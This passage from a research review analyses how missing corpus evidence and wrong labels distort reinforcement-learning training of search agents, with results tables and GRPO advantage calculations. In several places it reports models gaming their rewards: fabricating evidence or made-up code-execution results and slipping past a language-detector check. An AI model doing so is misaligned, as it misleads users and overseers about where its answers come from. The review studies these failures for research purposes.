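| GiGPO | 36.86 | 37.76 | 44.11 | 47.23 |
| IGPO | 36.44 | 40.54 | 43.70 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.76 | 35.60 | 42.57 | 44.63 |

The last two columns show the effect of training most clearly, because the test corpus contains the evidence in both. Training Search-R1 on Wiki-fixed instead of Wiki-18 raised its score from 43.69 to 49.49, a gain of 5.8 points. IGPO gained 5.4 points, GiGPO 3.1 and Tree-GRPO 2.1.

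Changing the test corpus had an even larger effect. The same Search-R1 agent, trained on Wiki-18, scored 36.15 when tested with Wiki-18 and 43.69 with Wiki-fixed. Most of the gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where the score rose from 43.82 to 60.77. This fits with the questions in that set coming from a Wikipedia dump a year newer than Wiki-18. Much of the apparent poor searching in published results on Wiki-18 may therefore be due to evidence missing at test time.

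With every method except Tree-GRPO, agents trained on Wiki-fixed did better than those trained on Wiki-18 even when the test corpus was Wiki-18 (second column). The gains were 3.7 points with Search-R1, 4.1 with IGPO and 0.9 with GiGPO. These gains are evidence against the explanation that agents trained on Wiki-fixed did better simply because they were used to the test corpus.

The gains from training were mostly on the kinds of question the agents had trained on. Tested on Wiki-fixed, Search-R1 gained 9.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, 7.0 on MuSiQue and 6.8 on HotpotQA, but only 0.2 on PopQA. Across the four methods, the average change on PopQA was close to zero. Every method gained between 1.8 and 4.2 points on Bamboogle, but its 125 questions are too few for much confidence. Better rewards therefore seem to have improved multi-hop research, with no sign of a benefit for simple lookups.

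The number of searches is not a simple explanation for the results. In tests on Wiki-fixed, the Search-R1 agent trained on Wiki-18 searched more than the one trained on Wiki-fixed, averaging 2.23 turns per question against 1.72. With the other three methods, the agents trained on Wiki-fixed searched more. For IGPO, the average was 2.99 turns after training on Wiki-fixed and 1.67 after training on Wiki-18.

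#### How the rankings change

A researcher who trained and tested on the incomplete Wiki-18 corpus would rank GiGPO first and Search-R1, the simplest method, third. The two methods swap places when the complete Wiki-fixed corpus is used for both training and testing.

However, only 1.1 points separate the best and worst methods when both training and testing use Wiki-18, compared with 4.9 points for Wiki-fixed. The top two methods in the second ranking, Search-R1 and IGPO, are also only 0.4 points apart. It is therefore safer to conclude that Wiki-18 hid differences between methods than that it reversed them. Zhao and colleagues also used different learning rates across methods to avoid training collapse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

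Zhao and colleagues conclude that correcting the corpus matters more than the choice of training algorithm. Among methods trained on Wiki-fixed, the best and worst scores differed by 4.9 points. Correcting both the training and test corpora raised scores by 8.9 to 13.3 points, which clearly supports the conclusion. The evidence is weaker for correcting the training corpus alone, which raised scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points.

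### Training only on questions that both corpora can answer

A Wiki-18 agent has two disadvantages. It trains on 3,321 questions whose rewards don't depend on finding the evidence, and it loses what it could have learned from those questions with the evidence available. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues removed those questions and trained agents on the rest, once with each corpus. They tested all the agents on Wiki-fixed.

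The gap nearly vanished. Search-R1 scored 45.81 and 46.09 with the two training corpora. The scores differed by no more than 0.3 points for GiGPO, 0.9 for Tree-GRPO and 1.0 for IGPO. Adding 295,331 documents to the training corpus therefore made little difference unless the training questions needed them. This also rules out the idea that Wiki-fixed is simply an easier or more useful corpus to train on.

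The column labels in the paper's summary table conflict with those in its detailed results, so it is unclear which score belongs to which corpus. This has little effect on the conclusion because the two scores are close. The next table uses their mean.

| Method | All questions, Wiki-18 | Answerable questions only | All questions, Wiki-fixed | Gain from removing the unanswerable questions | Further gain from making them answerable |
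|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 45.95 | 49.49 | 2.26 | 3.54 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 45.92 | 47.23 | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 47.36 | 49.12 | 3.66 | 1.76 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.45 | 44.63 | 1.88 | 0.18 |

The last two columns are simple subtractions that Zhao and colleagues do not report. By this estimate, roughly 2 of the 5.8 points Search-R1 lost came from bad rewards in training on unanswerable questions, and roughly 3.5 came from losing those questions as usable data.

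For the other three methods, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, more than half of the total gain came from removing the unanswerable questions. Averaged over all four methods, removing them raised scores by 2.4 points, and restoring the evidence added another 1.7. The harm from unanswerable questions varied less across methods, from 1.8 to 3.7 points, than the benefit of the additional usable questions, which ranged from almost nothing to 3.5.

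The split is rough because the runs also differ in their number of updates. At 32 questions per batch and one pass through the data, the full 9,000 questions make about 281 batches, and the 5,679 answerable ones make about 177. Some of the apparent value of the restored questions may come from longer training. The harm from the unanswerable questions may also be larger than it appears in the table, since the agents improved without them despite training on 37% fewer batches. Both corrections assume that longer training helps, but in the same study, agents that trained repeatedly on a small set often peaked early.

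Removing questions also changes the mix of questions. If 2WikiMultihopQA lost the most, the filtered set contained fewer examples of a kind that makes up almost a quarter of the test. The Search-R1 results are consistent with this. Training on all questions with Wiki-fixed gave 70.55 on 2WikiMultihopQA, while the two filtered runs gave 63.30 and 64.90. A cleaner control would remove 3,321 answerable questions at random from the Wiki-fixed run, so that it matched the filtered runs in length without losing one kind of question more than another.

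### How firm the differences are

Zhao and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across training seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Training the same agent with another seed gives a somewhat different score, so part of any gap between two single runs is due to chance.

Other researchers have measured this variation for similar agents. *SD-Search* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Wiki-18 using two reinforcement learning methods with five seeds each, and the average exact match had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for both methods. In *Search-E1* (2026), the standard deviation for plain GRPO was 0.7 points over three seeds. *DAGent* (2026) is closer in one respect, because it used Qwen3-8B. The standard deviations for its own agents were below 1.6 points over three seeds, on harder research benchmarks.

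If the standard deviation of one run is 0.8 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two independent runs is about 1.1. Search-R1's gain of 5.8 points would then be about five standard deviations, and Tree-GRPO's gain of 2.1 points would be less than two. If the standard deviation of one run is 1.6 points, Search-R1's gain would still be about two and a half standard deviations, but GiGPO's and Tree-GRPO's gains could individually easily be due to chance. All four gains have the same sign, which makes chance a less likely explanation for them together. The 2-point parts of the split are less certain than the total.

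Zhao and colleagues' other experiments give more reason for caution. They trained Search-R1 with different limits on the number of search turns and tested each agent under the limit it had trained with. The agents scored 49.49 with 4 turns, 44.29 with 8, 37.87 with 16 and 43.25 with 32. Longer limits may well make training harder, but that does not explain why the agent with 16 turns scored more than 5 points below the one with 32. Differences of this size between single runs can apparently arise from causes unrelated to missing documents. The main comparison also relies on the 49.49 score, the highest of any Search-R1 training run in the study. Repeating the Search-R1 runs on Wiki-18 and Wiki-fixed with a few more seeds would make the size of the effect much clearer.

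Cost probably explains why nobody has done so. The study comprised about 100 runs, each taking 3 to 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, half of which were used just to serve the corpus. Cost also kept Zhao and colleagues from repeating all the experiments with live web search, so their results apply only to local corpora. The corpus comparison also mainly used one model, Qwen3-8B. A larger model would remember more facts and might answer more of the questions that the corpus cannot answer, but it might also answer them consistently enough to produce fewer mixed groups.

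### Is a right answer from memory a reward error?

Zhao and colleagues treat rewards for answers from memory as noise. Their prompt supports this view, since it instructs the agent to base its answer strictly on what it retrieved and not to make up information absent from the documents. An agent that fills a gap from memory breaks this instruction, even if the answer is true. However, the reward doesn't enforce the instruction, and the prompt doesn't mention that the agent can decline to answer. An agent that reports that it found nothing scores 0, so guessing can't lower its score.

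Several other groups also regard such rewards as errors. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) calls the reward misaligned when an agent guesses from memory and then searches only to confirm the guess. Its method penalises reasoning steps that make no real use of retrieved evidence. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) goes further and sets the final reward to zero if the agent answers before recording any evidence, even when the answer is correct.

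In *SOAR* (2026), the Search-R1 baseline sometimes failed to retrieve a key fact, fabricated evidence for it, and still reached the right answer. Rewarding such a rollout may reinforce the fabrication along with the answer. This is a more serious problem than the use of memory in general, because a reader who checked the agent's reasoning would be misled about where the answer came from.

The opposing view is that searching for something the model already knows is a waste. *SAAS* (2026) subtracts a small amount from the reward for each search in a correct rollout if the question doesn't require searching, so a correct answer from memory earns the highest possible reward. *Search-G1* (2026) takes a position in between. It gives credit to direct answers when the model can answer without help, but if the agent searches, the credit depends partly on whether its answer relies on what it retrieved.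 Before training, its model could answer 14% of held-out Natural Questions items without searching.

The figures for Search-R1 suggest that each view is right in some cases. If an agent answers a question correctly in all eight rollouts without the evidence, it probably knows the answer, and calling the reward an error seems harsh. The reward also has almost no effect on training in that case. If the agent is right in only three of eight rollouts, its memory is unreliable, and the reward mostly separates lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The 866 mixed groups fit this second case, although a few may be mixed only because exact match rejected a correct paraphrase.

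The answerable-only control offers some evidence that doesn't depend on how one defines an error. Agents trained by all four methods scored higher without the unanswerable questions, so rewards on those questions seem to have done more harm than good when the test corpus held the evidence. On 2WikiMultihopQA with Wiki-18 as the test corpus, where missing documents matter most, agents that had practised answering without the evidence did better only with GiGPO, by 1.7 points. With the other three methods, the agents trained on Wiki-fixed did better, by 1.8 to 5.8 points.

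## What a wrong reward does to the training update

Zhao and colleagues' agents improved when the unanswerable questions were removed, so rewards on those questions had harmed training somewhat. GRPO scores each rollout against the average for all rollouts on the same question, so the harm one wrong reward can do depends on the other rollouts in that group.

### One matching guess among eight rollouts

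Take the audit's question about India's second-longest-serving chief minister, with its wrong label, "Indira Gandhi". Suppose that seven of eight rollouts search, read about chief ministers and give an answer that the passages support. The eighth finds nothing useful and guesses "Indira Gandhi". Only the guess matches the label, so the group has one reward of 1 and seven of 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, which gives

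$$\hat{A}_{\text{guess}} = \frac{1-0.125}{0.331} = +2.65, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{grounded}} = \frac{0-0.125}{0.331} = -0.38.$$

The update therefore reinforces the whole guessing rollout and discourages the seven grounded ones, including their sensible queries. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the guess's positive advantage is as large as the seven grounded answers' negative advantages combined.

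Length can make this worse because GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout, which concentrates a short rollout's advantage on few tokens. If the guess takes 50 tokens and each grounded rollout takes 500, each token of the guess gets a push 70 times as strong as each token of a grounded answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops both the length averaging and the division by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be +0.875 and −0.125, which are smaller but have the same signs.

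The next table shows how the advantages change with the number of rollouts that match the label.

| Matches out of 8 | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A matching answer has the largest individual effect on the update when it is the only match among the eight, but the total effect is largest when four match. When none or all of them match, there is no update, so training doesn't correct a model that already gives the wrong answer every time.

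A wrong label does the most harm when the model sometimes produces it. For the monkey in *The Lion King*, the label "Kwaheri" is just as wrong as "Indira Gandhi" is for its question, but few agents would ever answer "Kwaheri". In most groups, all eight rollouts would answer "Rafiki" and score zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. "Indira Gandhi" is a natural guess for a question about long-serving Indian politicians. If the model makes that guess in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups contain a match. If it makes the guess in 10% of rollouts, 57% of groups contain one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* states the general rule that a label influences training only if the current model can generate a rollout that matches it.

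Token F1 weakens this protection because a wrong label can steer training even if the agent never produces it in full. The answer "Rajiv Gandhi" shares one of its two words with the label and scores 0.5. If the other seven answers share no words with the label, the advantages are again +2.65 for this answer and −0.38 for each of the others, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

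### When random errors only slow training down

A wrong reward in one group may be offset by correct rewards in others. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when the correct ones win. They divide the possible answers to a question into good and bad, and assume that the scoring program makes mistakes at random. A good answer earns a reward with probability TPR (the true positive rate), and a bad answer earns one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The difference between the two is Youden's index,

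$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

J is 1 if the scoring is perfect, 0 if it is no better than chance, and −1 if it rewards every wrong answer and no correct ones.

To see how J enters the update, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a large group. An answer with reward r has the advantage (r − μ)/σ. The average reward is TPR for good answers and FPR for bad ones, so the gap between their expected advantages is

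$$\frac{\text{TPR}-\mu}{\sigma} - \frac{\text{FPR}-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

The mean cancels, and since σ is always positive, the gap has the same sign as J. For example, if half of the answers are good and the scoring is perfect, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2. If TPR drops to 0.8 and FPR rises to 0.1, J is 0.7 and the gap shrinks to about 1.4, which still favors good answers on average.

Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of the theory, p changes during training at the rate

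$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The factors p and 1 − p slow learning when nearly all the answers are bad or nearly all are good, since GRPO then has little to compare. The direction in which p moves depends only on J. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model improves. If J is 0, p has no tendency to move either way. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, so more training makes the model worse.

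Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition. When J is above 0, according to their theory, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the result it eventually reaches. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as when it is 1.

#### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using GRPO with groups of eight rollouts on 10,239 training problems. Unit tests gave the true verdict on each program, and the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, independently for each rollout. The results below are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

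| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The training update changed direction where the theory predicts. The model barely changed at J = 0 and lost almost all its ability at J = −0.1.

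The "rate, not fate" claim has less support. Every model trained with noisy rewards was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would have ended. They also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Their analysis shows that with the penalty, p settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more bad answers at that point. Search-R1's GRPO objective includes such a penalty, so even purely random errors could lower its final accuracy.

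The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, with false positives doing more harm, and the J/σ formula offers an explanation. When 87% of answers are bad, as at the start of this experiment, a false positive rate of 0.7 rewards most of them and raises σ to 0.44. With only false negatives, rewards are rare and σ is 0.19. The gap in expected advantage is therefore 0.68 with false positives and 1.56 with false negatives. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, 0.60 against 0.75, because nearly three-quarters of the groups in the false-negative setting contain no reward. These figures assume that all problems are equally hard, which is unrealistic, but they suggest that false positives are the more harmful error while an agent still fails most of its rollouts.

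### When the same question is wrong every time

The errors in this experiment were independent, so the same answer could score 1 in one rollout and 0 in the next. A wrong label such as "Indira Gandhi" instead produces the same error in every group and every pass through the data, so its errors never average out.

The value of J for such a question follows directly. No correct answer matches a wrong label, so TPR is 0. FPR is the share of the model's bad answers that match the label. Calling that share m,

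$$J = 0 - m = -m.$$

J is therefore never positive on a question with a wrong label. It is 0 if the model never produces the label, as with "Kwaheri", and −1 if every bad answer matches the label. The latter happens when a question has only two possible answers, as many in 2WikiMultihopQA do, because any bad answer must then be the wrong label.

In that worst case, σ is the square root of p(1 − p), and p rises at the rate

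$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

This is fastest when the model gives the bad answer half the time. When the model gives it once in a hundred attempts, the rate is less than 1% of the maximum, which matches the pattern in groups of eight.

An average J can hide this. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions have correct labels and 20 have wrong ones. The model is right in half of its attempts at every question, and on the 20 questions with wrong labels, half of its wrong answers match the label. Over all its answers, TPR is 0.8, FPR is 0.1 and J is 0.7. But J is 1 on the 80 questions and −0.5 on the 20, where longer training moves the model further towards the wrong answer. If the errors were random, the theory would predict that the model eventually gets every question right. The example is an objection to judging a training set by its overall error rate, not to Rad and colleagues' mathematics,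 which treats each question separately.

J is harder to apply when the label is correct but the corpus lacks the evidence. If "good" means true, J is 1 whatever the corpus contains. If "good" means supported by the corpus, the 866 questions with mixed results in Zhao and colleagues' study may have no good answers, which would leave J undefined. The reward would then only separate guesses that match the label from guesses that don't.

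#### Experiments with errors that are not independent

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, came closer to a wrong label by flipping all the rewards in a group together. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability f, the expected advantage of each rollout is

$$(1-f)\hat{A}_i + f(-\hat{A}_i) = (1-2f)\hat{A}_i,$$

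which points the right way as long as f is below one half.

Qwen3 8B was trained on 374 short Python problems. With reward flip rates up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the true losses may be larger. Independent flips lowered scores more than whole-group flips at the same rate. At 10%, the best validation score was 0.864 with independent flips of whole rollouts, 0.891 with whole-group flips, and 0.900 with clean training.

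Plesner and colleagues decided at random whether to flip the rewards each time a problem came up, and they say that their experiment does not model persistent errors. If a problem has a 20% chance of a flip on each pass, most passes correct the damage. If 20% of problems instead have a wrong label, the error repeats on every pass, so later passes don't correct it. A flip also rewards every wrong answer in the group, whereas a wrong label rewards only the wrong answers that match it.

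In practice, scoring errors cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on mathematics in which errors within groups of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this may only reflect the difficulty of the questions. A wrong label makes the clustering complete, because every correct answer in the group is marked wrong.

Errors can also depend on how the model writes its answer, in which case J at the start of training predicts little. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a scoring program that accepted every correct answer and any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3%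 for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to two quantities: how often the model produces the word when training begins, and the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under perfect scoring, of the outputs that contain the word. Rewarding a word the model already uses often can destroy accuracy if the word tends to appear in wrong answers, but only stops progress early if it tends to appear in right ones. False negatives were much less harmful. Even when the program rejected every correct answer written in English, training only slowed, because the models found ways around the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by repeating English words.

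A wrong label is only partly like these trigger words. Learning to answer "Indira Gandhi" earns a reward on only one question, but a habit of guessing famous names can earn rewards on many. The conditional advantage of that habit depends on how often such guesses are right.

### Can a model learn from incorrect labels?

In 2025 several groups reported that bad rewards work almost as well as good ones. The best-known result comes from *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Labels that were supposed to be incorrect also produced large gains.

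J is 0 for random rewards, so they contain no information about which answers are right, and the simple theory predicts no improvement. Researchers disagree about why models improved anyway. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, which they think amplifies habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and Gupta and Joshi report that the paper attributes the gains to the model's strength.

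Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods that use noisy and random rewards fail to transfer from Qwen2.5 to Llama or OLMo. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of task.

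*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested random and correct rewards on successive checkpoints of a model. Early checkpoints barely improved with either, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Some runs from mid-training checkpoints also reached high accuracy with random rewards. These results suggest that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has acquired but does not yet use reliably. They do not help a search agent learn which of two passages answers the question.

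#### Correct answers among the incorrect labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the results on incorrect labels by checking the labels. Shao and colleagues' set consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked wrong after comparing them with the reference answers. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of them and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference gave only one, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

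GPT-5 Pro then listed all the valid answers to each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge compared the "incorrect" labels with these lists. Samples were also checked by hand. This process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. The final hand check of 100 samples found no errors by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

When trained on the cleaned set of incorrect labels, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, which are both sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts, so the training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

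Zhu and Kang found that every level of label noise they tested lowered benchmark scores. The average drop grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels incorrect to 9.8 points with 100% incorrect.

These labels were the model's own mistakes, which are the worst kind of incorrect label according to the argument about J. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher with the incorrect labels than with the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

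One of Zhu and Kang's results fits the argument less well. They also tried random labels, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, which a model should rarely match. Most groups should then have had no effect, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, possibly because the rare matches were the only source of updates. A single match in a group of sixteen has an advantage of +3.87, and the set had no correct labels to counteract these chance matches. A few labels like "Kwaheri" among thousands of correct ones are probably much less harmful, but this experiment did not test such a mixture.

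#### Human errors in database questions

Zhu and Kang's second experiment, on Text2SQL, is closer to search agents. In this task, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Their models refined a query over several turns before giving a final one, and the reward depended on whether the final query's results matched those of a stored query. The labels came from BIRD, a widely used dataset with many human errors. Zhu and Kang corrected a random sample of 600 items by hand and found that 372 (62%) needed changes.

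Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original items than when trained on the corrected ones. Accuracy was measured on a test set that other researchers had corrected. The errors occurred naturally, often because of ambiguous wording, and they reduced accuracy even in models much larger than those used in most search-agent research.

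The losses look small for an error rate of 62%. Some of the faulty queries may still have returned the right results, and a model that learns wrong answers to many training questions can still learn useful behavior, such as checking the database's structure. Zhu and Kang's corrections therefore don't show how much accuracy would fall with each additional wrong label.

#### Evidence for greater tolerance

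Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that training was more tolerant of a similar kind of noise. They replaced some of the labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. They used only problems that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so every problem could produce mixed groups.

Most models trained with up to 30% of the labels replaced performed close to those trained on clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, but degraded at 50% on graph problems, which were probably rare in their earlier training. Llama models degraded at 50% in mathematics and science. In mathematics, they learned the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones.

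The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Rahman and colleagues' models "maintained gains" over their starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang compared their results with clean training, and a model can improve a good deal yet still finish several points below that standard. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the wider dispute similarly, since the studies that found noise tolerable mainly used random flips and the one that found it destructive used labels based on the model's own errors. One exception is an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which applied flips to whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

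Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest why J on individual questions is not enough to predict the effect on test performance. In mathematics, a sound method helps with many problems, while each wrong label may reward a different mistake. If so, updates that reward sound methods reinforce each other more than updates that reward mistakes. Whether this also holds for search depends on whether agents match wrong labels through unrelated accidents or through a common habit.

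### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If scoring errors were random and their rates known, a simple formula could remove their average effect. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections, which Zhu and Kang call PGBC and PGFC, for policy gradient backward and forward correction. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

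$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Good answers then receive an average reward of 1 and bad answers an average of 0, as they would with perfect scoring.

Individual rewards stay noisy after the correction, and dividing by J amplifies the noise when J is small. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel it and leave the advantages unchanged. Researchers therefore apply the correction after the normalisation.

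The forward correction adjusts the update itself and needs only the false negative rate. A small language model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking some of the answers that the scoring program rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without any correction in a test where the program rejected correct answers because of their format. With the ordinary errors of real scoring programs, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

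This recheck could help a search agent whose correct paraphrases fail exact match, but it would not detect an outdated label if the checking model compared answers with that same label.

Wrong labels break the assumption behind these methods. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which develops a related correction, requires J to be positive on every question, and in practice it estimates one pair of error rates for the whole dataset. On a question with a wrong label, J is zero or negative. Dividing by a positive average leaves the sign of the update wrong and makes the update larger. Reversing the sign would require knowing which questions have wrong labels, and anyone who knew that could remove those questions or fix their labels.

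Zhu and Kang gave PGFC the true error rate, but it still failed to recover the loss when half the mathematics labels were incorrect. They also tried Dr. GRPO and three other methods that change the clipping, discard groups with equal rewards or correct for differences between the sampling and training software. None of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. On the database questions, models trained with PGFC were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected labels, and for one model PGFC was clearly worse than no correction.

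Removing the wrong labels works when someone can identify them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model on labels that came from a majority vote among its own answers. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, as the vote became less reliable and training reinforced the vote's mistakes. Masking the wrong labels stabilised training, but the experiment needed the true answers to decide which labels to mask, so it is more useful for explaining the failure than for preventing it.

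### The missing experiment on search agents

None of these studies trained an agent to search a document collection, and no published experiment appears to have put a known share of wrong labels into a search agent's training data. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, found no training studies of scoring errors in agent tasks. The closest evidence is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of agents trained with and without the unanswerable questions. Most of the labels there were presumably right and the evidence was missing, so the comparison measures the harm from unsupported matches and lost practice better than the harm from wrong labels.

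The results from mathematics could overstate or understate the harm that wrong labels do in search. A search agent retrieves passages that can contradict a bad guess, while a model solving equations does not, so the agent may be less likely to match a wrong label. But outdated labels are often answers that were once widely known, and a model may have memorised many of them. Wiki-fixed would allow a direct test. Researchers could take questions whose evidence it contains, replace 10% or 20% of the labels with outdated answers, random names or the agent's own frequent mistakes, and compare the trained agents. This would show whether the agent's ability to produce a wrong label matters as much in search as the advantage calculation suggests.

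## What agents learn when reward does not depend on evidence

A wrong label changes which answers an agent learns to give. An outcome reward can also change how the agent searches, because it gives an answer the same score whether the answer came from a passage, from memory or from a guess. Researchers have found three easily confused habits in agents trained with outcome rewards.

An agent answers from memory when its answer comes from what it learned in training, whether or not it searched. Counting searches does not reveal this habit, because an agent can search only to confirm a guess. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* offers a better test, which compares the probability of the agent's next step when the retrieved passages are visible and when they are masked. If the probability hardly changes, the passages had little influence on that step.

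An agent that stops searching altogether has to answer from memory, and no passage can correct it. This is easy to detect because the logs contain no queries.

An agent accepts repetition when it treats a claim as established because several retrieved passages state it, even if the passages are copies of one another and give no evidence. This is almost the opposite of answering from memory, because the agent relies too much on the retrieved text.

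All three habits can also arise when the question, corpus and label agree. To show that mismatch causes one of them, researchers would have to change the corpus while keeping the reward the same, which they have rarely done.

### Training with good and bad search engines

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) nearly removed the evidence from an entire training run. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model four times, each time with a different search engine. The rest of the setup was the same: PPO, an exact-match reward, questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, Wiki-18 as the corpus, and three passages per search.

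Each agent used one of four search engines for both training and testing. The first returned random passages. The second, BM25, ranked passages by the keywords they shared with the query. The other two used E5, the retriever from the Search-R1 setup. One of these ran an exact search for the closest passages, and the other ran a faster approximate search that misses some of them.

| Search engine | Retrieval recall | Average EM on seven sets | EM on Natural Questions | EM on HotpotQA |
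|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.217 |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | 0.341 | 0.404 |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | 0.468 | 0.372 |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | 0.481 | 0.433 |

The agent given random results quickly learned to avoid searching. The agent using BM25 gradually searched more, refining its queries to make up for poor results. The agents using E5 settled on a moderate number of searches and trained more steadily.

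One test question asks which Hells Angels member stabbed someone at a 1969 rock concert, and the label is "Alan Passaro". The agent trained on random results did not search. It placed the stabbing at Woodstock, made up a name for the victim and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent correctly identified the concert as Altamont, but two further searches returned a passage about fossils named after the Rolling Stones, and it gave a wrong name. The agent with exact E5 searched once, retrieved the article on the victim's death and answered correctly.

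Avoiding a useless search engine is a sensible response to the reward. A random passage takes up space and uses one of the agent's limited actions, and it never makes the label easier to find. The agent's score of 0.241 therefore came entirely from unsupported matches. That score is lower than the 0.276 that the same group's model reached when it trained without a search engine from the start, so the early searches may have held back the agent's learning.

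BM25 was weak on some datasets, but it beat approximate E5 on HotpotQA and on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the scores were 0.370 and 0.287. Many multi-hop questions contain unusual names, which keyword search finds well.

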